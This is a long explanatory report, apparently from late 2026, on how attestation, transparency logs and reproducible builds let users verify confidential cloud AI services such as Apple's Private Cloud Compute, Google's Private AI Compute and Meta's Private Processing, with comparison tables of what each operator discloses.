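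Even with the files, inspectors may not know what the software does. Programmers write readable source code, and a compiler turns it into the binary that the server runs and measures. An operator could publish harmless source code and log a binary built from different code.

Reproducible builds let an inspector test the operator's release by rebuilding it from source and comparing the files. *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (Reproducible Builds, 2026) defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce bit-for-bit identical files.

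1. Download the source code for the version named in the log.
2. Install the same versions of the compiler and other tools.
3. Build the release and compute the measurements that a server running it would report.
4. Compare them with the log entry.

If a binary rebuilt from the source code matches the logged one, whatever an inspector finds in the source also applies to the logged binary, and the attestation report shows that the lawyer's server is running that binary. The inspector must still trust the compiler, since a tampered compiler could insert the same hidden code into everyone's build.

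Two ordinary builds of the same source code rarely match. *Reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026) lists some of the causes: a compiler records the name of the folder it worked in, an archive stores the user's ID number, or several processes finish in a different order. Any one of these changes the hash, but developers can remove them with enough effort. The Go team removed ten such causes, and since August 2023 its tools have produced identical output on any machine. It's FOSS reports that 98.29% of processor-independent packages in forky, a version of Debian Linux, now reproduce, with 23,731 passing and 414 failing. Outsiders still cannot rebuild software whose source is secret, such as NVIDIA's GPU firmware.

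Without a reproducible build, researchers can still study the logged binary. They can decompile it into approximate source code, run it in a laboratory and watch where it sends data, or compare it with the previous release to see which parts changed. These methods may well reveal a program that copies every prompt, but they are slow and could easily miss a function that reacts only to one customer's name.

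A build service can also sign a statement of which source code it used. Checking that signature is much quicker than rebuilding the software, but users then have to trust the build service. On 11 May 2026, attackers exploited that trust by getting their own code into the automated build process of TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages, and publishing 84 malicious files. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, a project that sets standards for signed build statements, reports that the files carried valid signatures made through Sigstore, naming the right repository and build process. If a package was reproducible, an independent rebuild would have exposed the attack, because a clean build from the same source would have produced a different file.

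Rebuilding would probably not have exposed a similar attack on AsyncAPI, another set of JavaScript packages, which Microsoft (2026) described in July. The attacker put malicious code into the source, and the official process built and signed it. Anyone who rebuilt the packages from that source would have obtained identical files. Only somebody who read the source or watched what the program did could have noticed the malicious code.

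An old release with a known flaw still passes the laptop's inclusion check, much as outdated GPU firmware still matches the hashes NVIDIA published for it. Nobody can remove the release's entry from the log, and an inclusion proof does not show that an entry is the latest. The laptop therefore also needs a rule, such as a minimum version or an expiry date for each release.

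## How Apple's Private Cloud Compute decides which servers to trust

Apple builds the transparency-log check into its iPhones, iPads and Macs. Suppose the lawyer opens the draft settlement in the Notes app on a Mac and asks for a summary. The Mac sends this task to Private Cloud Compute (PCC) and encrypts the text only for servers that hold a certificate from Apple and attest to running software in Apple's log. Apple extended PCC to Google Cloud in 2026 and still runs the original servers, which use its own chips.

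In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software that Apple's devices use to access Private Cloud Compute (PCC). They found that the device decides in the background whether to use PCC, does not tell the user, and has no setting that restricts it to local models. On macOS 15.4, proofreading and rewriting stayed on the Mac, while summaries, lists and suggested email replies went to PCC.

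### Five requirements

Apple set five requirements for the system in 2024.

| Requirement | Meaning | Main mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | A server uses a request only to answer it and keeps nothing afterwards | Deletion after each answer, and new disk keys at every restart |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, without relying on outside parts such as load balancers | Encryption from the device to the server, which runs only code signed by Apple |
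| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff cannot bypass the protections, even during an outage | No remote login or debugging tools, and only preset logs and statistics |
| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot pick out one user without attacking the whole system | Hardware checks, anonymous tokens, an outside relay, and few servers per request |
| Verifiable transparency | Researchers can inspect the software and confirm that it is what the servers run | A public log, published software, and devices that refuse anything unlisted |

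Each server, or PCC node, has the same security hardware as an iPhone, including the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that guards the node's keys. The operating system is a cut-down version of the software in iPhones and Macs. A node can run only the programs on a list that Apple has signed and approved for that node. The Secure Enclave loads the list, and nobody can add to it while the node is running. The node also prevents programs from generating new code as they run.

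Data-centre staff normally fix a faulty server by logging in remotely, which would also let them read or copy users' data. Apple left remote-login software out of its Private Cloud Compute servers. AI Engineer's *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2025), based on a talk by Jonathan Mortensen, explains that this is stronger than forbidding administrators to log in, because a rule would leave the login program in place for someone to misuse. The servers also have no general-purpose logging. Staff receive only records whose format Apple has fixed and reviewed in advance, and a separate program filters these records before they leave the server.

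### From the factory to a certificate

Apple certifies a PCC node's keys only after the server has reached the data centre and passed further checks, whereas NVIDIA certifies its GPUs' keys during manufacture.

1. During manufacture, Apple makes an inventory of the node's components and takes high-resolution images of them. It then seals the server and activates a tamper switch.
2. At the data centre, several Apple teams compare records from independent sources, and an observer from outside the company monitors the process.
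3. Apple holds a signing ceremony, a scripted procedure that can cover thousands of nodes. A program asks each node for its measurements and compares them with the approved values in the transparency log.
4. Each node must pass all five of the ceremony's checks. Apple requires a documented chain of custody, genuine and untampered Apple chips, and a configuration that meets its published policies.
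5. A group drawn from three Apple teams has to take part before the certificate authority, which is kept offline, signs the node's certificate. The certificate covers keys that depend on a secret unique to that node's Secure Enclave.

The details of the ceremony come from EY's *2025 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an accounting firm's audit of the provisioning process from July 2024 to July 2025. The ceremony also includes a check that the signing hardware has not issued certificates on any other occasion. Without this check, an insider could secretly certify the key of an ordinary computer. That computer could then report any measurements, including those of an approved release, and the lawyer's Mac would accept them.

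The Mac cannot repeat the factory or data-centre checks. It can only confirm that Apple's certificate authority signed the result. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) therefore warns that attestation gives users limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes a similar service on Intel and NVIDIA hardware, likewise criticises Apple for both running the service and vouching for the machines.

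Apple houses some of the system in space rented from Digital Realty, Equinix and NEXTDC, and relies on those companies for physical security there.

### A token that does not name its owner

Apple pays for the computing, so it needs a way to limit use. Most services require users to log in, which ties every request to an account. Apple instead gives devices anonymous tokens. Mortensen compares them to arcade coins, which a customer buys at the counter and can then use in the machines without being identified.

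The tokens rely on blind signatures, which let Apple sign a number without seeing it. In simplified form, Apple has a public key (N, e) and a private key d. The device picks a token number m and a random number r, and sends Apple the disguised number

m′ = m · rᵉ mod N.

Apple signs it by raising it to the power d:

s′ = (m′)ᵈ mod N = mᵈ · r mod N.

The device divides by r, which leaves s = mᵈ mod N, a valid signature on m. Anyone can check it by confirming that sᵉ mod N equals m.

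For example, take N = 55, e = 3 and d = 27. With m = 7 and r = 3, Apple receives 24 and returns 29. The device turns this into 28, and 28³ leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 55. When the device later spends the token, Apple sees 7 and 28. It cannot match them to 24 and 29, because any token it has signed would fit for some value of r. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, and the real protocol hashes and pads the token number first.

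Dittmar and colleagues describe how a Mac gets tokens for PCC requests in two stages. The Mac first identifies itself to Apple's Identity Service, which checks that the Mac may use PCC and blind-signs a long-lived token. The Mac then sends this token to a separate Apple service, which blind-signs a batch of one-time tokens for its requests. The second service limits how many tokens a device can get without identifying the device's owner.

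The Mac's internet address could still identify the user, so the Mac sends its traffic through a relay run by another company, which AI Engineer identifies as Cloudflare. The relay sees the Mac's address but cannot read the traffic, and Apple receives the traffic from the relay's address. This works as long as Apple and the relay's operator do not combine their records.

To see whether the system behaves as documented, Dittmar and colleagues copied and altered the tokens on their own devices.

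| Change to the tokens | Response from PCC |
|---|---|
| Tokens from another Mac | Accepted, even when only one of the two kinds came from the other Mac |
| A one-time token used again | Accepted between two and five times |
| An expired one-time token | Refused |
| A long-lived token overwritten with zeros | Refused |
| A long-lived token with only its type, random number and signature overwritten | Accepted |

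Apple's documentation said that PCC checks whether a one-time token was derived from the long-lived token sent with it. The first result contradicts this.

The researchers also found that the number in a one-time token is not random. The device computes it as

SHA-256(long-lived token || salt),

where the salt is an extra value stored with the one-time token. Someone who had both tokens and the salt could work out which requests came from the same device. Apple reduces this risk by giving all three only to the node that processes the request.

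These flaws mostly weaken Apple's defences against overuse. They do not reveal the text of a request, and an attacker would still need a valid one-time token. Apple acknowledged the findings and clarified its documentation, but did not change the protocol or the checks. The last result in the table also matters to anyone reading Apple's published source code, because the code checks the long-lived token's signature, but this check does not seem to be switched on in the running service.

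### From the list of nodes to the answer

Once the Mac has its tokens, the lawyer's request proceeds as follows.

1. The Mac asks PCC's load balancer for nodes. It gives the information needed to find the right model, but nothing that identifies the lawyer.
2. The load balancer returns a small set of nodes that are likely to be free.
3. The Mac checks each node's certificate and attestation. It rejects any node whose measurements do not match a release in the log.
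4. The Mac encrypts the request, which contains the settlement, the choice of model and its settings. It then encrypts the key to this request separately for each node that passed.
5. It sends everything through the relay with a one-time token attached. A gateway at Apple checks the token but cannot decrypt the request.
6. A node recovers the key, decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token inside and runs the model.
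7. The node returns the summary and deletes the request.

Dittmar and colleagues traced step 3 to privatecloudcomputed, a program on the device. Apple has published the program's source code, so a researcher can compare it with what the device does.

Apple's Security Guide, the technical manual for PCC, has one appendix on the contents and validation of the evidence a node supplies, and another on how to communicate with the log. It also has a chapter on "transitive trust", according to a copy of its contents list published by ConductAtlas. When a request needs more than one node, one node checks the attestations of the others on behalf of the user's device. The device can rely on this if the first node's software performs the check properly, which researchers can examine because that software is in the log.

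The program that runs the model deletes each request once it has answered. The node also regularly replaces the memory areas that handle user data, in case something was left behind. At each start, the Secure Enclave picks a random encryption key for the disk that holds temporary data and never stores it, so nobody can read the disk's earlier contents after a restart. Until then, deletion depends on the software working correctly.

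Apple said in its 2024 announcement that no user data remains after the response. The contents list now includes a Multi-Turn Agent, which handles conversations over a lasting connection and keeps limited information between requests, so some data presumably has to remain from one answer to the next.

### Why only a few nodes can read each request

Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a node despite the hardware checks. It therefore limits how much that attacker could read, an approach it calls target diffusion.

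The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose PCC has 1,000 nodes, and an attacker can copy all incoming traffic and use one node's private key. If devices encrypted their requests for every node, the attacker could read all of them. If a device encrypts each request for 20 nodes chosen at random, the attacker can read 20 in 1,000, or 2%. With more compromised nodes, the chance of reading one particular request rises:

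| Compromised nodes out of 1,000 | Chance that at least one can decrypt a given request |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 34 | 50% |
| 100 | 88% |

An attacker would need to break into 34 servers to have a 50% chance of reading the lawyer's settlement. Apple argues that somebody would probably notice an attack on that scale.

The attacker could improve the odds by also taking over the load balancer and putting the compromised node in every set of 20. But nothing the load balancer receives identifies the lawyer's request, so the attacker would have to do this for everyone. In the example, an uncompromised load balancer would include a given node in about one set in 50, so anyone comparing 50 sets would notice a node that appeared in all of them. Apple says outsiders can audit the selection statistically in this way. Smaller biases would be harder to spot because the load balancer already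 selects ready nodes more often than others.

To send only the lawyer's requests to the compromised node, the attacker would need the relay's help to recognise the lawyer's internet address. Anonymity may not help much once a compromised node has decrypted a request, because a draft settlement usually names the client and often the lawyer too.

### The log and the research tools

Apple's log lists the measurements of all code that runs on PCC, but Apple may publish the matching software images up to 90 days after logging, or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. If Apple logged a release on 1 March, nodes could use it for requests that day, while researchers might have only hashes to examine until 30 May. Husain and Nguyen (2026) note in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that, according to the Security Guide, the delay applies only in specified circumstances.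 PCC shares code with iPhones, so publishing a repaired PCC release could expose a flaw that Apple has not yet fixed on phones. The mention of updates suggests that this is one reason for the delay.

The images include unencrypted copies of the Secure Enclave's operating system and the bootloader, which starts the main operating system. Apple had not done this for any earlier platform.

In October 2024, Apple released a Virtual Research Environment that runs the node software on a Mac with an Apple chip and at least 16 gigabytes of memory. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use it to list releases, check the log's consistency, download the software, start it in a virtual machine and send it requests. They can also modify the software and run it under a debugger. The programs that handle user data are identical to those on a real node, but Apple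 had to adapt the startup process and the core of the operating system. The environment is therefore better suited to checking whether a release copies prompts to disk than to testing the physical server.

Apple also publishes source code for some of the components that matter most for security, including those that create and check attestations, the program on the user's device that enforces the log check, and the filter for outgoing logs. Ecosyste.ms' *Private Cloud Compute (PCC)* dates the public code repository to 24 October 2024. Researchers may use the code only for security research and verification.

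Apple pays for reports of flaws, with these maximum rewards:

| Attack | Result | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| Remote attack on request data | Running any code with any permissions | $1,000,000 |
| Remote attack on request data | Access to a user's request or sensitive details about it | $250,000 |
| Attack from a privileged position in the network | Access to a user's request or other sensitive information | $150,000 |
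| Attack from a privileged position in the network | Running code that the attestation does not cover | $100,000 |
| Faulty deployment or configuration | Accidental disclosure of data | $50,000 |

Someone who could run unattested code on a node could bypass the transparency log, because the node's measurements would not show that code.

### What outsiders can confirm

A researcher can confirm that a published image matches its log entry and can study what the software does, but cannot rebuild the image from source, because Apple publishes only part of the code and the builds are not reproducible. Inspection is also slow because Apple has removed the symbols from the binaries, which are names that help a reader recognise each function. *OpenPcc* gives Apple partial credit on this point, and gives Google's and Anthropic's designs none, because neither company had published binaries or source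 code.

Husain and Nguyen tested how much a device can conclude from the log check alone. They were concerned about Apple Reference Image, a feature announced in September 2026 that sends raw photographs to PCC to verify where they came from. They built a small imitation of PCC with two server programs, both listed in a log. Each program resized a photograph and returned it, but one also saved information about the picture.

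The saved information was a gradient, the set of numbers that training uses to adjust a model. For a simple first layer with weights W and biases b, and a training error ℓ, one neuron's gradients satisfy

∂ℓ/∂W = (∂ℓ/∂b) · x,

where x is the picture as a list of numbers. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives back x. With 27 photographs, both programs passed every check and returned identical files. The second program kept about 48 kilobytes per picture, enough to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly. When the researchers removed that program from the log, the client rejected it.

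The test shows that a logged program can still do harm, but not that this program would succeed on PCC. The imitation server could write to an ordinary disk, while a PCC node loses its disk encryption key at every restart and restricts what data can leave. Researchers could also find the extra code in a published release if they looked in the right place. Husain and Nguyen found no evidence that Apple trains models on users' photographs. They recommend blocking persistent storage and outgoing connections unless a task needs them and independent reviewers have checked them.

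Outsiders have less evidence about the log's operator, Apple itself. The research tools can check the log's consistency, but they cannot by themselves rule out a split view, and Apple's 2024 announcement mentions no outside witnesses. The lawyer's Apple device keeps a record called the Apple Intelligence Report, and a researcher could check the releases in that record against the public log.

The public has only Apple's description of the hardware and the auditors' opinion of it. The component images, the tamper switches and the outside observer's work produce evidence within Apple, but none of it reaches the user's device.

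### Are the model's weights measured and published?

The lawyer may also want to know which model wrote the summary. Apple says model files on a node have the same protection as system files on a Mac, which the Mac checks against a tree of hashes. A node should therefore detect altered weights on its disk.

The lawyer cannot learn from this which weights Apple approved. Apple promises to attest and log "all code", but its announcement does not extend either promise to the weights. Husain and Nguyen write that a reviewer would need to examine more than ordinary code, including weights, configuration, and signed disk images that contain data but no programs. According to ConductAtlas, the Security Guide also covers settings and files that Apple can send to nodes between restarts. A measurement taken at startup may therefore miss some of what affects an answer.

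Apple does not appear to publish the weights either. Its promise to release software covers the operating system, applications and other executables. The research environment includes "demonstration models", and Dittmar and colleagues report that the production models are not openly accessible. A researcher can therefore watch how the software handles a settlement, but cannot rerun the lawyer's request on the production weights.

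Dittmar and colleagues could study the model only through its answers. Apple offers no general chat program for PCC, so they wrote one and used it to send the model thousands of exam questions from a Mac with its security protections switched off. On MMLU, a standard general-knowledge test, the model did noticeably worse than Apple had reported for the same style of prompt, which included five worked examples. The researchers mainly suspected differences in settings, but they could not rule out that Apple had benchmarked a slightly different model from the one it was serving.

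Their tests ran from December 2025 to early March 2026. Google and Apple announced a new model in January, so the researchers repeated some of their questions to see whether PCC had switched to it. The results were the same, so they concluded that the model had not changed. This is good evidence against a switch to an entirely different model, but a lower-precision copy of the old one could well have given the same results.

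## How Apple, Google, Meta and others combine these parts on shared hardware

Apple designed the chips, servers and software for its original Private Cloud Compute (PCC). In June 2026 it began running part of the service in Google Cloud, on NVIDIA's GPUs, Intel's processors and Google's Titan security chip. Google and Meta run comparable services for Pixel phones and WhatsApp, and smaller companies sell confidential inference to businesses. All use attestation, but they differ in what the user's device checks itself and how much outsiders can inspect.

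### Apple's service on Google's machines

Apple built its newest models with Google, using the technology behind Gemini. The most demanding tasks, which Apple says include complex reasoning and the use of software tools, now run on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud. A request to summarize the lawyer's draft settlement might still run on an Apple chip, while a request to compare it with twenty earlier settlements might go to the GPUs in Google Cloud.

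Google owns these machines, so Apple has to consider the risk of a malicious host. The host cannot read a confidential virtual machine's memory, but the two share a processor, so the host can learn some information through side channels, such as how long certain memory accesses take. Chip makers do not promise to prevent all such attacks. AMD treats several kinds as outside the scope of SEV-SNP, according to *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), Meta's white paper on its own service.

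Apple includes the host in the attestation, whereas most confidential services leave it out because they assume it is hostile. Apple's rules on public inspection and staff access cover everything from the firmware through the host's operating system to the application. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla write that Apple and Google built an open-source host stack for this purpose. The processor still isolates the virtual machine, so an attacker spying from the host would have to defeat that isolation and also either exploit a flaw in the approved host software or replace it without changing its measurements.

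For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also bases software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. If an attacker stole a key that signs Intel's attestation reports, they could forge a report for a server that copies prompts, but the forgery would not be enough if Google's Titan chip also had to attest to that server's software. Apple's announcement does not specify which vendors attest to which components, so this pairing is only an example. A second root of trust makes evidence harder to forge, but it would not help against a flaw in the GPU itself, which has to process prompts unencrypted.

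Attestation can show that a chip is genuine but not where it is. Someone could buy a genuine server, open it in a laboratory and extract its keys. On Apple's own servers, the certificate from the signing ceremony guards against this, since Apple certifies only machines it has tracked from the factory. For Google's machines, Apple keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware in the PCC fleet. According to InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time*, the ledger means Apple tracks every physical component independently of Google, but Apple claims less in its own description. Apple calls the ledger cryptographically verifiable but does not say in its announcement whether the public can read it or whether users' devices check it.

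Inside the servers, Apple separates the software most exposed to attack from the attested keys. An attacker can send a malformed request that exploits a bug in the program reading it, so Apple first parses each request in its own isolated process. Apple also regularly restarts the inference software that many requests share, which limits how long an intruder could stay there. The keys are kept in a separate confidential virtual machine that accepts no outside input. An attacker who took over the inference software might read the requests passing through it, but could not simply copy the keys and use them on another computer.

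### What Apple had delivered by December

Apple planned to phase in its protections during the summer preview, which presumably ended with the release of iOS 27. Scott (2026) reports in *Hedy AI Brings Apple Private Cloud Compute To Its Meeting Assistant* that iOS 27 had launched by 17 September. It is less clear which protections were working by then.

| What Apple announced in June | State of the public evidence |
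|---|---|
| PCC runs on NVIDIA GPUs in Google Cloud | In use since June, according to NVIDIA |
| The full set of protections follows over the summer | Preview over, but completion unconfirmed |
| A technical talk at the Confidential Computing Summit | Given in June |
| An updated Security Guide later in 2026 | Two updates by 8 October, with no sign of a Google Cloud chapter |
| Published binaries, research tools and access to live servers | Promised again in the June talk, but delivery unconfirmed |

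ConductAtlas tracks changes to companies' documents. Its *Change record* (2026) shows an update to Apple's Security Guide on 7 July and a minor one on 14 August, with nothing later by 8 October. The July version has new chapters on agents, image generation and the analysis of home security video. Its contents list has no chapter on Google Cloud or NVIDIA, and the hardware chapter still describes custom-built servers. Apple had given itself until the end of the year, so the promised update was not late in October, but researchers still lacked the document they would need to check the June claims in detail.

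Users cannot easily tell where a request went. Apple's privacy page of 14 September explains how to export a record of the requests that PCC processed, but it does not mention Google Cloud.

In July, Apple introduced a permission prompt that appears before certain features, such as the tools that generate shapes in its office apps, send data to Google Cloud, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026). The conditions forbid Google from training its models on the data or keeping it long-term. MacDailyNews treats these requests as part of PCC, but the ban on keeping data gives some reason to doubt this, because PCC is supposed to make keeping it technically impossible, which would make a ban largely unnecessary. Users who see the prompt therefore can't be sure that their request has PCC's protections.

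Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reported that Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, proposed four levels of security for cloud AI in the June talk. At level 0, users rely on the operator's policies. Level 1 adds a sealed, auditable environment with measured boot. Level 2 adds public transparency and anonymous requests, so that the operator cannot single out a user. Level 3 adds defences against side channels and tampered hardware. Apple's measures in Google Cloud closely fit level 3 of its own scale. Google and Meta aim for most of level 2 in their own services.

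### Google's Private AI Compute

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models for features on its Pixel phones. The Recorder app, for example, uses the service to summarise transcripts in more languages, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. The models run on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, instead of NVIDIA GPUs.

Suppose the lawyer records a meeting with the client on a Pixel and asks for a summary. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief, describes roughly this path:

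1. The phone exchanges its credentials for an anonymous token and connects through another company's relay, which hides its internet address.
2. It opens an encrypted connection to a front-end server, which runs in an AMD confidential virtual machine, and checks that server's attestation.
3. The front-end server passes the transcript over encrypted connections to other servers and to the TPUs.
4. A Gemini model writes the summary, and the system discards the transcript when the session ends.

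The phone checks only the front end. Behind it, servers check one another, and each receives its credentials only after Google's internal system has compared its attestation with internal reference values. TPU attestation starts from the Titan chip. Google says its hardened TPU platform has security properties "comparable to a typical TEE", and nobody can open a command line on it. But the phone receives no evidence from the TPU that it could check against an outside manufacturer's key.

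Apple also lets one server check others on a user's behalf, but it publishes the software that does the checking. Google's 2025 release gave outsiders less to examine. It published the hashes of its server programs in a ledger before the programs handled any traffic, but it did not publish the programs themselves, so an outsider could see that Google had approved a program with a certain hash but not what the program did. Google instead gave outside auditors access to binaries and source code, and NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed the system. The brief does not say whether the ledger covers the Gemini weights.

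For later releases, Google planned to let experts inspect the attestation evidence exchanged between phone and server, open more code to inspection, and specifically include the service in its bug bounty. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* that in September 2026 Google published an updated brief, the results of an independent audit and a tamper-proof public record of its server software. Pogorelec writes that devices "will be able to" verify the software before sending personal data, so this check may not have been fully in place then.

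The same update announced a larger change to Private AI Compute, which had erased everything when a task ended. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) describes a planned memory that lasts between sessions and works across a user's devices. Google would store each user's information in an encrypted database, and the keys would stay on the user's devices. When a model needed the information, the device would connect to an attested enclave, which would decrypt the data, answer the request, save anything new and re-encrypt the database.

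Stored memory makes the attestation check more important. In the original design, a malicious server program could copy only the transcript the lawyer had just sent. With the memory unlocked, it might also read what the lawyer had said in earlier months. Google presents its examples, such as opening assembly instructions on a laptop after viewing them through smart glasses, as possibilities rather than finished products.

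In November 2026 Google also released its first confidential TPU, the 8tx, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. Google paired it with AMD processors instead of its own. TechRadar suggests this is probably because the software that auditors had examined runs only on the type of processor AMD and Intel make. It is unclear whether Private AI Compute uses the new chip.

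### Meta's Private Processing

WhatsApp encrypts messages from one user's device to another's, so Meta cannot normally read them. An AI feature that summarised messages on ordinary servers would let Meta read them. Meta built Private Processing to offer such features while keeping messages private, using AMD processors with SEV-SNP and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. Meta published the first version of the system's white paper in June 2025 and the third on 20 October 2026.

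If the lawyer asks WhatsApp to summarise forty unread messages from the client, the app first obtains an anonymous credential and connects through a relay run by Fastly. Meta's load balancer then chooses a server without access to the lawyer's identity. The server creates a fresh key pair and returns a certificate containing an AMD attestation report, which covers the public key, the app's nonce and the log records for the software on the server. The app has AMD's root key, minimum firmware versions and the log's public key built in, and it sends no messages unless every check passes.

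When the virtual machine starts, it compares the GPU's report with NVIDIA's reference values and shuts down if they differ. Meta also restricts the virtual machine to the firmware versions used in its own data centres. The app does not check the GPU directly, but it can rely on the result because AMD's report covers the software that makes the comparison.

The server that receives the messages, called the orchestrator, may pass them to other servers that run the models. It checks those servers' attestation in the same way and sends them the data over encrypted connections. The app includes its own minimum firmware versions with each request, and the orchestrator applies the stricter of its own requirements and the app's. An orchestrator with an outdated policy therefore cannot accept servers whose firmware is older than the app allows.

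Cloudflare keeps the log. Meta submits the hash of each new release, and Cloudflare signs it together with the time and a sequence number. According to a footnote in Meta's white paper, this is a simple log, not a hash tree. Researchers can download its entries, but they cannot use the short consistency proofs that a hash tree provides, so they would have to keep copies and compare them. Users also have to trust Cloudflare to publish everything it signs. But Meta cannot approve a secret release by itself, because the app requires Cloudflare's signature.

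The log covers more than programs:

| Item | Hash in the log | Who can inspect the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and virtual machine images | Yes | Researchers whom Meta considers eligible |
| Lists of withdrawn releases | Yes | The same researchers |
| Identities of authorised server processors | Yes | The same researchers |
| Model weights | Yes | Meta |
| System prompts | Yes | Meta |

Meta's list of authorised processors probably serves a similar purpose to Apple's hardware ledger. A key from a genuine AMD chip in somebody's laboratory should fail the check because the chip is not on Meta's list.

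Meta's log entries for weights and prompts go beyond what Apple has promised. If a Meta employee changed the system prompt overnight, as happened with xAI's Grok, the new version would need its own log entry before a server could use it. Researchers could see that something had changed, but they could not read the prompt or tell whether the model behind a logged hash was the one Meta had described.

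Meta also limits how long a release stays valid, which an inclusion proof cannot do. Virtual machine images expire after weeks and models after months. Meta publishes the list of withdrawn releases every three hours. Each signature on the list is valid for 24 hours, so a server that kept presenting an old list to hide a withdrawal would fail the app's check within a day.

Some data leaves the protected environment by design. When a question needs current information, a model inside the TEE writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which forwards it to a search engine. Meta allows up to five queries of 100 characters per question and does not attach the user's identity. But a query that short can still include the name of the lawyer's client and the subject of the dispute. Attestation would not detect this, because the approved software is working as intended. Users can switch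 web search off, and the app shows them the exact queries.

Even in the October 2026 version, Meta describes researchers' access to its programs mostly in the future tense. It promises to release the programs with each update, but will delay this, typically by up to 90 days, when an update contains security fixes that a supplier wants kept secret. The app can run its own checks without this access, but researchers need it to find out what the logged programs do.

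### Services that businesses can buy

Tinfoil sells access to AI models in confidential virtual machines and publishes the code that runs there. A developer at the lawyer's firm would use Tinfoil's client library, which runs the checks automatically before sending a prompt. According to Tinfoil, the library first confirms that the hardware is genuine and has the right security settings, then checks the software against GitHub and Sigstore's log. Developers can also customise the checks.

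Of the services described here, Tinfoil, through Modelwrap, gives the fullest evidence about the weights of public models, because outsiders can recompute the hash. This is easier for Tinfoil than for Apple, Google or Meta, because it mostly serves other developers' open models and has no secret model of its own to protect. Tinfoil's client guide describes checking a report signed with Intel's or AMD's keys. It lists NVIDIA as another root of trust, but does not say whether the client itself checks the GPU's report.

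A client can also check a service without a transparency log. The company sol pbc makes a journal app that runs a small model on the user's computer, or the same model in Microsoft's cloud if the computer is too old. *Confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes how the app itself checks AMD's report, the virtual TPM and the GPU's evidence. The approved values are part of the open-source app, so the company has to release a new version to change them. This works for a small service with few updates, but a company that updates its servers every week, as Meta does, would have to release a new version of the app each time. It also relies on every user getting the same app, which a user can confirm only by comparing their copy with the published release.

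Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service on 16 September 2026. Model Vault gives each business customer a separate deployment of Cohere's models. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the new tier uses Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP together with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere registers the approved hardware and software values with Intel Trust Authority, which compares them with the machine's evidence when the machine starts.

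A Cohere director told Kerner that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether the service verifies the machine for each request or only when it starts. A check before each request could stop the law firm from sending a document to the wrong machine. If the report only arrives with the answer, the firm can discover the mistake only afterwards. Customers can check the evidence themselves with open-source tools.

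At launch, Cohere had not published the software that serves its models, but it planned to, so that auditors could look for code that logs or exports data. Until it does, a customer can learn that the machine runs the software Cohere approved, but not what that software does. Because each customer has a separate deployment, Cohere also knows which customer each machine serves, so it cannot hide one user's request among millions as Apple and Meta do. A business customer with a contract may not expect anonymity, however.

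Companies can also build their own service from rented parts. In *Verifiable, private AI*, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced a preview of Google Cloud virtual machines that combine AMD processors with NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. Google also released open-source software for encrypting prompts. One half goes into the customer's app and the other into the server program inside the TEE, and the app sends a prompt only after the two have set up an attested connection. Customers who use Confidential Space, Google's product for sharing data between organisations, can verify it with Intel Trust Authority instead of relying on Google's own verifier. The announcement mentions the host software that Google built with Apple only as part of PCC, so a firm that rents these machines may not get Apple's additional protections.

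### The services compared

The table shows what each company had described publicly by early December 2026. "Unclear" means that its public descriptions do not settle the point.

| Service | Hardware root | CPU and GPU evidence | Weights measured | Log operator | Binaries or source public | Automatic client check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple PCC, own servers | Apple | Apple's chips attest the server | Protected on disk, but no promise to log them | Apple | Binaries and some source code | Yes |
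| Apple PCC on Google Cloud | Intel, NVIDIA and Google's Titan | Covers the virtual machine, GPU and host, but details are unpublished | Unclear | Apple for software approval, other details unclear | Host stack is open source, binaries promised | Yes |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD and Google's Titan | Phone checks the AMD front end, and Google's internal system checks the TPUs | Unclear | Google | Hashes public, with code access for auditors | Yes, for the front end |
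| Meta Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | App checks the AMD report, and the virtual machine checks the GPU | Yes, but the model is private | Cloudflare | Binaries promised to eligible researchers | Yes |
| Tinfoil | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | Client checks the CPU report, GPU check unclear | Yes, and anyone can recompute the hash for public models | Sigstore | Source code | Yes |
| Cohere Model Vault | Intel or AMD, and NVIDIA | Intel Trust Authority checks the machine at start-up | Unclear | No public log announced | Source code promised | Unclear, though customers can run their own check |

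## Whom a user still has to trust

Attestation and public logs replace many of an operator's promises with evidence, but people still design the chips, sign the certificates, write the software and keep the log. Some of them could make the lawyer's laptop accept a server that exposes the settlement, and the table shows what each could do on their own. The times are rough estimates because they depend on who is looking.

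| Party | What it could do alone | What would reveal it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Certify a key held by a program that imitates its chip | A leak, or a list of the machines that should exist | Possibly never |
| Certificate authority for the servers | Certify an ordinary computer as an approved server | An audit of the signing equipment's records | Months |
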